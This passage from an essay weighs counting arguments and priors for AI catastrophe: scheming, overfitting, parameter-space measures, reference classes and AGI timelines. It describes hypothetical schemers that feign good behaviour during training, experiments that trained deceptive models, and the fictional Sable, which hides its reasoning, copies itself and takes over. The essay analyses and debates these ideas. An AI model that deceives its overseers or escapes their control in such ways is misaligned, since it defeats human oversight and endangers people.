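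### The parallel with memorizing

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answered Carlsmith in 2024 on the AI Optimists blog. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they apply the same reasoning to a question whose answer we already know, which is whether training should be expected to produce networks that overfit. A network overfits when it learns its training examples but does badly on new ones. To do well on new examples, it has to compute a fairly specific function (a rule that assigns an output to every input), while a network that overfits can give almost any output for inputs it hasn't seen. By this reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit, so we should expect training to select one of them.

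Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions, a number with about 430 million digits. The network trained on only 992 of the problems. Fixing those answers still leaves 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions, and only about one in 10^185,000,000 of them gets more than half of the remaining problems right. Yet networks trained this way learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

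As with Keynes's urn, the assumption rules out learning from experience. If every function is equally likely, 992 correct sums do not make the next sum any more likely to be correct.

Belrose and Pope reject the idea that networks simply can't compute the bad functions, citing experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples. Those networks were almost perfect on their training examples but scored below 53 percent on new ones, where guessing would give 50. An ordinary network scored 98.5 percent. So the bad networks exist, often with parameters close to those of good ones, but ordinary training doesn't find them. Wider networks also usually do better on new examples than narrow ones, although the counting argument implies that they should overfit more because they can compute more functions.

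Belrose and Pope conclude that both arguments misuse the principle of indifference. Each goes from the claim that more networks have a property to the conclusion that the network we get will probably have it. That conclusion would follow only if training were about equally likely to produce any of the networks.

Someone could try to defend the argument about scheming with Huemer's rule, which allows equal probabilities only for the possibilities that explain the others. If an AI had a separate "goal slot" whose contents determined its behavior, we could assign equal probabilities to goals but not to functions. The rule would then exclude the argument about overfitting but not the one about scheming.

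Belrose and Pope doubt that AIs will have such a slot. Training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts, and a network that had to be ready for any goal would have to keep a lot of information its actual goal doesn't need. They think AIs learn many habits that different situations trigger, and that "goal" is our name for a pattern in the resulting behavior.

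Belrose and Pope add that even an explicit objective inside a system may not work like a goal. For example, a hospital system might use a language model to propose plans for operations and a second program to pick the plan it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough proposals to choose from, the system might pick a plan in which the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. But they don't expect it to pick a plan to blackmail the hospital's administrator, because a program that learned from past medical records wouldn't rate such a plan as especially safe.

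That seems right for this hospital system, but less so for an AI that works out for itself how to achieve its goals. Carlsmith replied that people buy a ticket to New York because they want to go there, and a goal like that does explain behavior. But even if AIs have goals of this kind, Huemer's rule doesn't support the count. Training gives an AI its goals, so it comes earlier in the order of explanation, and any equal probabilities would have to be assigned at that stage.

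Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Refuting the counting argument doesn't justify this number, because it removes a reason for a high probability without giving a reason for a low one. Alexander made much the same complaint about Cowen. Belrose and Pope do offer some other reasons. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. But they give these reasons only briefly and leave the details for a later essay, so their estimate is much more confident than their main argument supports.

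### Was overfitting a reasonable thing to expect?

Carlsmith replied that it had been reasonable to worry about overfitting before anyone knew the answer. Belrose and Pope agree that many people worried. They write that before the rise of deep learning, researchers commonly assumed that models with more parameters than data points would overfit, and a popular textbook from 2006 illustrates the danger with curves that pass through every data point but go wildly wrong in between.

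Carlsmith illustrates the point with Bob again. Suppose Bob's city has a thousand movie theaters and a hundred golf courses, and you learn that he played golf one afternoon last week. You would have lost a bet that he went to the movies. But if the city also has a thousand Chinese restaurants and a hundred Mexican ones, you could still reasonably think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food on Saturday. Carlsmith also asks what Belrose and Pope would use instead of indifference. If you know only that one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer, it is tempting to give a resident named Mortimer P. Snodgrass about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the murderer.

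This defends the hazy argument well, but not the strict one. Someone who gave overfitting a 60 percent chance could have changed their mind after a few experiments, whereas someone who relied on the count of functions would have been wrongly and almost completely certain of overfitting.

The success of neural networks is harder to interpret as evidence about scheming. Carlsmith says this success would be good evidence against scheming if we could name a property that training favors and schemers lack. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but a schemer could have a simple goal. Another is behaving the same way during and after training, but a schemer pursues the same goal throughout and changes its behavior only because its opportunities have changed.

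Overfitting is also easier to detect than scheming. Researchers can test a network on new examples, and they had years to learn which methods prevent overfitting. A schemer would try to pass any test of its motives that it recognized. If early attempts to train advanced AI produced a schemer, developers might not find out in time to correct their methods.

### Functions and parameter settings

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has himself made a counting argument for scheming, objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions, which no sound counting argument does. In his view, such an argument should use the prior of the training process, meaning how probable each kind of network is before we take the training data into account. Many parameter settings can compute the same function, and the more settings compute a function, the larger its share of the prior.

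He explained the mistake with data points that lie on a straight line. The mistake is to count only one way to learn the line, but countless ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. There are also countless programs that draw the line, because you can take a short one and fill the rest of the memory with comments that do nothing.

The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a network has 20 parameters, each of which is 0 or 1. A simple rule that fits the data uses 5 of them, and the other 15 make no difference. Memorizing the data uses 15 parameters to store the examples and 4 to determine the network's outputs on new inputs, which leaves one that makes no difference.

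| | Functions | Settings for each function | Settings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 1 | 2¹⁵ = 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Memorizing | 2⁴ = 16 | 2 | 32 |

The network has a 16/17 (94 percent) chance of memorizing if every function that fits the data is equally likely, and a 32/32,800 (about 0.1 percent) chance if every setting that fits the data is equally likely. Both calculations use indifference, but the second applies it to the network's settings, which developers do choose at random when they start training.

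The second method doesn't automatically count against scheming. In an exchange about the AI Optimists essay, Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. A program that contains only "the goal is" can take whatever comes next in its memory as its goal. It is therefore shorter than a program that also has to specify helpfulness as the goal, and many more complete programs contain it.

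Suppose that in our 20-parameter network a helpful goal uses 8 parameters, which leaves 2¹² = 4,096 helpful settings. A schemer's goal can be left to chance, but its extra reasoning uses some parameters. If that reasoning uses 5, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 schemers, which make up 89 percent of the helpful and scheming settings combined. If it uses 11, there are 2⁹ = 512 schemers, which make up only 11 percent. So the answer depends on whether the specific goal or the extra reasoning uses more parameters, which is close to the comparison Carlsmith tried to make.

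Belrose and Pope accepted that counting functions is a mistake, but they thought the argument was most naturally read as doing so. They also objected that nobody had shown that schemers take up most of the parameter settings. Hubinger's calculations concerned idealized computers that run randomly chosen programs, and he agreed that real networks differ from these in many ways. He also said it is hard to connect a realistic prior over parameters with something as complicated as deception.

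He put more weight on experiments in which he and his colleagues deliberately trained models to deceive. Later safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Critics replied that this shows how hard it is to remove deception once someone has trained it into a model, but not whether deception would arise by itself.

### What experiments show about the prior

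Random parameters favor simple functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The network can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions. Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, but random parameters produce each simple function far more often than they would if all functions were equally likely.

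The strength of this effect depends on how we draw the parameters. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that in a "chaotic" regime, each simple function is still more probable than each complex one, but there are so many complex functions that together they have most of the probability. So besides measuring the parameters, we have to know how the developers set up the network, which they can tell us for a real network.

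Even with the right prior, gradient descent might not behave like a random draw from the settings that fit the data. Earlier experiments conflicted on this. When researchers drew random networks until one fit a training set of up to 32 examples, that network did worse on new examples than one trained by gradient descent. Another group, using more data, found that typical networks that fit the data often did as well as trained ones or better.

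Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the amount of data explains the conflict. They tested three network designs on images of handwritten digits and of clothing, with 30, 300 or 600 training examples. Gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the number of examples grew. If this holds for much larger networks, the share of parameter settings that produce a behavior may be a reasonable guide to whether training will produce it. But these networks had at most about 150,000 parameters and sorted pictures into ten categories. Nobody has measured what share of a large model's parameter settings would make it a schemer.

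Belrose has since worked on measuring such shares. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated that random parameters would have about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model. They also found that networks that overfit occupy smaller regions of parameter space than those that do well on new examples. This fits the idea that training finds good networks partly because they occupy larger regions.

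We can infer little from the size of a target, as the number for Pythia shows. The tiny probability is for drawing that particular model at random, without any training. Training still produced it, and many other models would have served its developers just as well.

### Do most possible goals leave no room for people?

The argument about scheming considers only AIs that do well in training. A broader and older argument starts from all the goals that an AI could have. Gyges collects several statements of it in the 2026 critique *Counting Arguments and AI*. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that if a superintelligence got its utility function (a measure of how much it values each outcome) at random, nothing it did with the galaxy would seem worthwhile to us. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be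 aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

The first statement is about a random goal, so it may well be true without being evidence for or against the second, which is about an AI that somebody has trained.

Yudkowsky also makes a weaker claim that doesn't need probabilities. In 2008 he pointed out that there are so many possible minds that almost any consistent description will fit at least one. This is a good answer to the claim that a very intelligent AI couldn't possibly have a stupid or hostile goal. But to say that most goals are hostile, we need a way to weight them, and to say that our AI will probably be hostile, we need weights that reflect how people build AI.

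The probability of a goal depends heavily on the choice of measure. Suppose we write goals as strings of 0s and 1s and choose each digit by tossing a coin. A goal that takes a million digits to describe then has a probability of 2^(−1,000,000), and a full description of what people care about might be at least that long. But an AI that has learned from human writing already represents many of the relevant ideas. Carlsmith considers a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals. Fifty digits are enough to pick out any one of them, so if every step of training could halve the number of candidates, fifty steps would leave only one.

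But training can halve the number of candidate goals only if those goals lead to different behavior. If a schemer would behave well whether it wanted paperclips or staples, rewarding good behavior won't distinguish those goals from each other or from a real desire to help. This is the pessimists' best point, and it is about how training works rather than how many goals there are.

Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument about what an AI could do with the world. Even if it didn't set out to kill people, they write, "We would not be its favorite things, among all things it could create." Suppose an AI could arrange the matter within its reach in a million ways, 1,000 of which include living people, and will choose the one its goal ranks highest. If we treat every ranking as equally likely, the chance that people survive is 0.1 percent. If we then split each lifeless arrangement into ten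 by describing it in more detail, the chance falls to about 0.01 percent, although the AI and its goal haven't changed.

Here we treat all of the AI's possible rankings as equally likely. This is similar to the error in the list of futures but not quite the same, because the AI then chooses its favorite arrangement rather than a random one. People may well be in that arrangement if the AI's goal gives real weight to their survival. If it doesn't, and the AI is powerful enough to rearrange everything, they probably won't be. To decide how likely each case is, we have to think about where the goal comes from.

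Gyges compares this reasoning to the creationist argument that evolution could never have found a working protein because nearly all possible proteins are useless. Evolution builds on existing proteins rather than picking them at random. The proteins that detect red and green light in our eyes are about 96 percent similar, so the green one is fairly easy to make from the red one, though it would be very hard to make from scratch. Gyges argues that developers similarly build AI from human data and earlier models, and can study each model before they build the next.

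That is a good reply to a claim about random minds. But Gyges also says that "vanishingly unlikely" makes sense only as a comparison between the sizes of two sets, which is too strong. We know enough about rockets to say that one built by a few amateurs in a garage is vanishingly unlikely to reach Mars. Yudkowsky and Soares could have a similar causal reason for their claim. The words "no matter how it was trained" make this harder to believe, because a causal reason should depend at least partly on the training.

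### Do the pessimists rely on ignorance?

According to one of the book's online answers, an AI might steer toward something other than what its developers trained it to want because "there are many ways to perform well in training." This reason combines a causal claim with a count. The causal claim is that training selects for performance and doesn't directly select for the reasons behind it. The count is the assumption that most of the reasons that could produce good performance are bad ones.

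One participant in the later exchange about Belrose and Pope's essay doubted the second part. In a 2023 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games, the AI learned to collect it, even though astronomically many strange strategies would also have fitted those games. The participant argued that if "many ways to perform well" were enough to make good behavior unlikely, we should also have failed to build useful image classifiers and assistants.

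Byrnes replied that the AI in that game was incapable of scheming. It didn't know it was in training, so it couldn't perform well just to serve some other goal. For a system that can do this, nearly every long-term goal is compatible with good performance, and moving the coin won't change that. He agreed that if scheming were ruled out for other reasons, counting arguments would provide negligible evidence of doom.

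Another participant defended the broad claim by saying that most goals are misaligned on every measure that seems reasonable. If that were true, we wouldn't have to choose between measures. But it also seems reasonable to use a measure on which a model that learns to be helpful in English will be helpful in French, and current assistants do carry over their training in this way. If the claim is only that most goals are misaligned on most reasonable measures, it is another counting argument, about measures instead of goals.

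### Comparing the two errors

If every item on a list is treated as equally likely, the probability of catastrophe is 1 percent on a list of ninety-nine harmless futures and one catastrophe, and 99 percent on a list of ninety-nine goals that lead to catastrophe and one that doesn't. The same person could write both lists without learning anything about AI, so anyone who rejects the first number because of how it was produced has to reject the second too.

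But the pessimists have one advantage. Training is a real process that begins with a random draw from a distribution that developers know, so there is a fact about how often a given training method would produce a schemer. In principle, researchers could measure this by training many models the same way and examining them, though they would need a way to recognize schemers. No similar process picks from a list of a hundred futures, so we can't study one to find out which list is right.

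The case for scheming also includes an argument that doesn't depend on counting. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* examines which motivations cause behavior that training would reinforce. These include wanting reward, a collection of habits suited to different situations, and an almost arbitrary long-term goal that the AI can serve by behaving well for now. The third is scheming, so this argument gives us reason to take scheming seriously even if only one long-term goal could motivate it. It doesn't establish how likely each kind of motivation is, and dividing the probability equally among the three would again rely on counting.

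People who expect AI to go well have arguments that don't depend on counting either, such as the record of earlier technologies. They could also adapt Carlsmith's hazy argument and say that there seem to be lots of ways for AI to turn out fine, so without a strong reason to think it won't, we should take that possibility seriously. This is about as good as the hazy argument for scheming, and the two are compatible. Someone who accepts both can put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent or 70 percent, but can't dismiss either catastrophe or a good outcome just by pointing to the number of alternatives.

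## What could give catastrophe its weight, if counting futures cannot?

We can count past events instead of possible futures, as Scott Alexander does in his first reading of Cowen. He supposes that people have made about a hundred important inventions since they began farming. Humanity survived them all, which suggests a base rate of about 0 percent for catastrophe.

Alexander answers by choosing different cases. About a dozen times, he says, a sapient species has produced a more intelligent successor, as when *Homo habilis* gave way to *Homo erectus*, and every time the successor wiped out its predecessor. Now the base rate seems to be about 100 percent. He isn't arguing that AI is certain to kill us. He is showing that people can go on swapping one set of past cases for another, a game that writers on the forum LessWrong call "reference class tennis". (A reference class is the set of past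 cases from which we take a base rate.)

Choosing a reference class is a lot like choosing a partition. AI fits both classes, because it is an invention and its developers hope to make it more intelligent than they are. Even within one class, we have to decide what counts as a case, and that decision can change the probability a lot under Laplace's rule of succession, the formula behind the 101/102 for the urn. If s out of n past cases ended in a certain way, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too.

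| Past cases | Ended in extinction | Probability for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 inventions of any importance | 0 | 0.01% |
| 100 major inventions | 0 | 1% |
| 10 inventions that changed nearly everything | 0 | 8% |
| 12 more intelligent successors | 12 | 93% |

The first three rows describe the same history. But each row at least contains things that happened, unlike a list of a hundred imagined futures, and we can ask whether those things resemble AI in ways that matter.

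A good reference class shares the features that would cause the outcome. Fire can spread by itself, but neither it nor a printing press can make plans. If the danger from AI comes from systems that pursue goals against our wishes, we learn fairly little from a record of inventions that couldn't do this. The successor species did have goals, but they also competed with their predecessors for food and land, and nobody designed, tested or sold them. Their record is also doubtful, because a species can disappear by gradually evolving into the next one rather than being wiped out.

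The record of inventions has another weakness. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it, so anyone who looks back will find zero extinctions. The record still has some value, because people would have survived to record an invention that killed half of humanity, and no invention has done that.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of the invention class in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object that both utopians and pessimists treat it like a separate species. Someone who mostly agrees with them could still give the successor class some weight. With 90 percent on the hundred inventions and 10 percent on the successors, the risk of catastrophe is about 10 percent, nearly all of it from the successors. The risk therefore depends much more on how seriously we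 take the comparison with a new species than on how many harmless inventions we can list.

We can also take the base rate from past predictions. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) starts from the principle that crazy things rarely happen, which favors skepticism about any claim that superintelligence will soon transform the world. But crazy-sounding predictions about AI's abilities have done rather well. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the same forecasters less about how fast AI improves, but a much weaker reason to distrust their 0.38 percent estimate for extinction, which also depends on what capable systems would do.

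### Waiting for advanced AI

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) is the most careful attempt to get a probability from very little information. Davidson asked when researchers would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and learned each year only how much work had gone into AI and that AGI hadn't arrived. He then considered what that person should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive.

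A quick estimate from Laplace's rule puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 20 percent. If each year is a trial, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66 and the chance of another failure was 65/66. The chance of failing for 16 more years is 65/66 × 66/67 × ... × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, or about 80 percent.

Davidson identifies two serious problems with this. Before any failures, the rule gives a trial a 50 percent chance of success, so in 1956 it would have given AGI an even chance of arriving within a year. The rule's predictions also depend on how we divide time:

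| Length of a trial | Trials in the first ten years | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 5 | 83% |
| One year | 10 | 91% |
| One month | 120 | 99% |

This is partition dependence again, with slices of time as the cells.

Davidson replaces the 50 percent with a lower first-trial probability, based on how long comparable projects take. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then in the simplest version of his model the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + n) after n failures. He prefers a first-trial probability of about 1/300 per year, which gives AGI a 4 percent chance of arriving by 2036. If the trials are monthly instead, the first-trial probability has to be about twelve times lower, and the chance by 2036 is still 4 percent. The length of the trial stops mattering because the starting probability now depends on the history of other projects rather than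 the number of trials.

That history doesn't determine the first-trial probability very precisely. One of Davidson's reference classes is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 major advances, which took a median of 75 years. Taken alone, this would suggest a probability of about 1/76, but the list leaves out projects that never succeeded. Another class, technologies that transform work and society, contains few cases and suggests a lower probability. Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak and accepts anything from 1/1000 to 1/100.

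It also matters whether progress depends on time, on researchers' labor or on computing power. He tried all three, and got these probabilities of AGI by 2036:

| What a trial measures | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researchers' labor | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The last two give higher probabilities because Davidson expected labor and computing power to grow quickly, which means more trials in the coming years. Counting trials in months instead of years keeps the same assumption, but counting them in computing power assumes something different about what produces AGI. Relying on intuition, Davidson gave each of the three 30 percent of the initial weight and reserved 10 percent for the possibility that AGI can't be built. He arrived at an 8 percent probability of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

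*Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* explains the method, and in the discussion of it one critic objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at AGI, let alone its probability. Davidson defends the trials as a way to produce a reasonable spread of probability over how much effort AGI will take, and says they don't have to be real for that. He also found that models with several required steps gave similar answers once a few decades had passed.

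A more serious limitation, which Davidson acknowledges, is that the method leaves out how close researchers seem to be. The calendar version, rerun at the end of 2026 after 70 failures, gives a 2.6 percent chance of AGI within ten years. In November 2026, as Williams recounts, a mathematician at Anthropic working with its model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In the calendar version, 2026 would count as one more failure. Davidson intended the number only as a starting point for people to revise, and his later work considers the details. In September 2026, according to his author page at Forethought, a research organization, he published an article arguing that a shortage of data would slow an explosion in AI capabilities but wouldn't prevent it.

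None of these figures is a probability of catastrophe, because AGI could arrive without causing one. We also can't simply apply Laplace's rule to catastrophe. Given 70 years without one and 74 years left until 2100, the rule would give AI a 51 percent chance of killing everyone by 2100. It would also give AI a 51 percent chance of making humanity permanently safe from extinction by then. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can't add up to 102 percent.

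### One decade among many

Some skeptics in online debates reach the opposite conclusion by counting decades. They argue that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the probability that it arrives in any particular one, including the next, is far below 1 percent unless there is strong evidence for that decade.

Dividing the probability equally among decades requires choosing how many decades to count. Each decade's share falls below 1 percent only if we count more than a hundred, which assumes that superintelligence could easily take a thousand years to arrive, or if we assume that it will probably never arrive. Someone who gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving within a century, spread evenly, gets 2.5 percent per decade. In the calendar version of Davidson's model, an event has less than a 1 percent chance of happening in the next ten years only if its first-trial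 probability was below about 1/920, which is close to the bottom of the range he accepts for AGI.

Decades also differ in ways we can observe. We would expect superintelligence to arrive in a decade when AI has recently improved very fast, companies are spending heavily to build it, and some leading scientists think it may be near. The present decade is one of the few that fit this description.

Skeptics can reasonably reply that fast early progress doesn't mean the goal is close. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do. The plans were a great advance, but the first general-purpose electronic computer was another hundred years away. However, the same history is a reason not to dismiss each decade separately. In 1940, someone could have argued that such a machine was unlikely to arrive in the 1940s because that was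 only one of countless decades in which people might build it, but ENIAC was running by 1945.

### When the outcome is easier to predict than the path

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Cowen that detailed stories about the future are improbable. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a long story about an AI called Sable that takes over the world. In *Resources for Part II*, part of the book's online supplement, they say the story isn't a prediction, and that a few choices are enough to make any particular path very unlikely. But they think the outcome can be much easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to the same outcome.

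In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Lincoln Quirk reviews the book and quotes its two opening examples. One is that your ticket for tomorrow's lottery will almost certainly lose, even though nobody knows which numbers will win. The other is that an ice cube in hot water will melt, even though nobody can calculate where each molecule will be after ten minutes.

Both predictions rest on counting. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results, and only one matches your ticket. The molecules in the glass can be arranged in vastly more ways with the ice melted than with it intact. In both cases, we also know why each possibility deserves about the same weight. A machine mixes the lottery balls, collisions mix the molecules, and we have seen many tickets lose and many ice cubes melt. If a similar process made the AI futures on a list about equally likely,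 counting them would be reasonable too.

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human. You can't predict its moves, because you would have to play as well as it does to do so, but you can easily predict that it will beat you.

Most possible sequences of moves don't lead to a win for Stockfish. Suppose that on each of 40 turns it has 30 legal moves, and only three of them keep it on course to win. If it moved at random, its chance of staying on course for the whole game would be one in 10⁴⁰. If it picks one of the three good moves 99.9 percent of the time, that chance is about 96 percent. Nearly all the games that are likely to happen end in a win, because Stockfish rarely plays the other moves.

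This also explains how we can be confident of the result even though every move surprises us. When a beginner makes a bizarre move, we think they are more likely to lose, but if Stockfish makes the same move, we assume its search found something we missed.

The chess comparison supports the claim that if an AI is much better than humanity at getting its way, it will probably get its way. In chess, we also know the program's goal, because its programmers built it to win. The comparison doesn't show whether a superintelligence would have a goal that leaves no room for people. Suppose you were certain that it would reach its goal, but only 30 percent confident that the goal would be fatal to us. Your probability of catastrophe, if someone builds it, would be 30 percent, no matter how many routes it could take. Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument about goals, and they can't make it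 by counting possible goals.

Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would decide to. He also objects that the comparison with melting ice suggests the prediction is almost as certain as a natural law. The book admits that easy predictions sometimes fail. One of its examples is Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her.

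### What the critics say is missing

Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, argues that the book hasn't shown that nearly all paths end in disaster. He says we don't know how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds one. Different answers to each question could lead to different outcomes. In the book's scenario, the AI Sable has to hide its thinking from its developers, steal a copy of itself and get into biological laboratories. Kraus says more careful people could have made each step harder. Billions of other AI agents might also get in Sable's way.

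Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that blocking one route leaves the others open, just as blocking one of Stockfish's threats doesn't save the game. But this assumes that the gap in ability is already huge. They answer the suggestion that other AIs could help us by saying that we wouldn't know how to keep those AIs on our side, which assumes that alignment is hard. So their confidence that all paths end in catastrophe depends on the answers to Kraus's questions.

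The sharpest disagreement is over timing. The book says that engineers can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that those ideas must then work on the first AI that is strong enough. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) asks why there should be a sharp line between the two. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to conquer the world. If AIs spend a long time at intermediate levels like this, developers can observe problems and correct them, as they did with cars and planes. The question is a good one, although the three have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

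The supplement answers with an analogy. If you raise dragons that don't like you, how slowly they grow makes little difference, because they will roast you once they mature. This would be a good answer if we knew that the young dragons were hostile and that training couldn't change them. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* similarly criticizes the book (IABIED for short) for sounding as if it assumes a sudden leap, even though it tries to adopt a broader view of AI progress.

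In the Sable story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the time it finishes training, yet its developers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus called these assumptions unrealistic. Less than a year later, Claude helped prove the hypothesis, and no takeover followed. A pessimist can say that AI has now reached the level where the story begins, while a critic can say that this is the intermediate period in which people get to notice problems and fix them.

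### Gradual change as the endpoint

Other people think the predictable outcome is slow change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast people and organizations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. Suppose AI discovers a thousand promising drugs next year. Most of them would still need clinical trials, which take years. This is true whether the drugs come from one company or ten, and whether the models are good or superb.

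This argument has the same structure as the one about Stockfish. The details are uncertain, but nearly all the paths pass through human institutions, which move slowly. Some evidence also supports it. In a 2026 post, Narayanan points out that many software teams now have AI write almost all of their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

But people worry most about paths that bypass institutions, such as the release of an engineered virus, which doesn't have to wait for a regulator the way the sale of a drug does. Narayanan thinks people can stay in control as long as enough steps in AI development still need them, but that this could change if AI ran the whole process of improving AI by itself. He proposes regulating that kind of closed loop. Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform rather than leaving institutions as they are, and they call society's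 ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defense against AI risks.

Gradual change could also end badly. Slow adoption makes some catastrophes less likely and gives us more time to prevent others, but if people hand over a little more control to AI every year, humanity could still lose its say over the future without any sudden event.

### How evidence moves a starting probability

Reference classes, models of waiting times and arguments about endpoints can each give us a prior, the probability we start from before considering further evidence. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with Scientific American, Yudkowsky said that an accurate belief requires both a good enough prior and strong enough evidence. If the evidence is strong enough, it may not matter whether someone started from a list of two futures or a hundred.

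Suppose we observe something that is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Under Bayes's rule, we multiply the odds of catastrophe by five. A prior of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99, which become 5 to 99, or about 5 percent. A prior of 50 percent means odds of 1 to 1, which become 5 to 1, or about 83 percent. The table shows the results for weaker and stronger evidence.

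| Strength of the evidence | Starting from 1% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 1 against catastrophe | 0.04% | 3.8% |
| 5 to 1 against | 0.2% | 17% |
| 5 to 1 for | 4.8% | 83% |
| 100 to 1 for | 50% | 99% |
| 2,000 to 1 for | 95% | 99.95% |

Evidence of 5 to 1 for catastrophe leaves the two people further apart in percentage points than when they started. Bringing them within five points of each other would take evidence of about 1,860 to 1, or five independent observations of the kind we just considered. Evidence against catastrophe would need to be only about 19 to 1, because one of them already thought it unlikely. In either case, their odds would still differ by a factor of 99, as they did at the start. That difference hardly matters to someone who ignores any risk below 10 percent, but it matters a lot to someone who would pay to reduce a risk of 4 percent and not one of 0.04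 percent.

The way we divide the futures can also affect how strong the evidence seems. Suppose the only possibilities are catastrophe, a harmless future where AI stalls, and a harmless future where AI transforms the economy under human control. We then observe very fast progress, which has a 50 percent chance in the catastrophe and transformation futures but only a 10 percent chance in the stall. With equal priors, the average probability of fast progress in the two harmless futures is 30 percent, so observing it favors catastrophe by 5 to 3. If we split the stall into four kinds, each with the same 10 percent chance of fast progress, and give all six futures equal priors, the average falls to 18 percent and the same observation favors catastrophe by 25 to 9.

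But the evidence also partly corrects for the splitting, because fast progress makes all four kinds of stall less likely. Before the observation, catastrophe had a probability of 33 percent on the shorter list and 17 percent on the longer one. Afterward it has 45 and 36 percent. Evidence can correct for added harmless futures only if it counts against them. If we had instead split the future where AI transforms the economy, observing fast progress wouldn't have helped, because fast progress is as likely in that future as in catastrophe.

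### The evidence of 2026

In November 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of progress at Anthropic. According to Williams's report of it, Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI itself. People who expect AI to improve itself beyond human control predicted something like this. The acceleration is evidence against the futures where AI stalls, so it somewhat raises the probability of catastrophe.

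Many people who expect a good outcome also predicted that AI would speed up research, so the finding is only weak evidence for catastrophe over a future in which AI transforms the economy and people stay in charge. Kapoor and colleagues add that such measurements mostly cover tasks where success is easy to check. In their first tests, they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is some evidence that AI research will keep needing people, at least for a while. But Narayanan gives the result little weight in his forecast, because the agents may soon overcome these limitations.

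Incidents are even harder to weigh. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, describes how safety fears took over public discussion of AI in September. The triggers were a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Some people took these events as warnings. Sinha sees the reaction as a kind of panic that recurs at least once a year and is encouraged by misleading language about AI.

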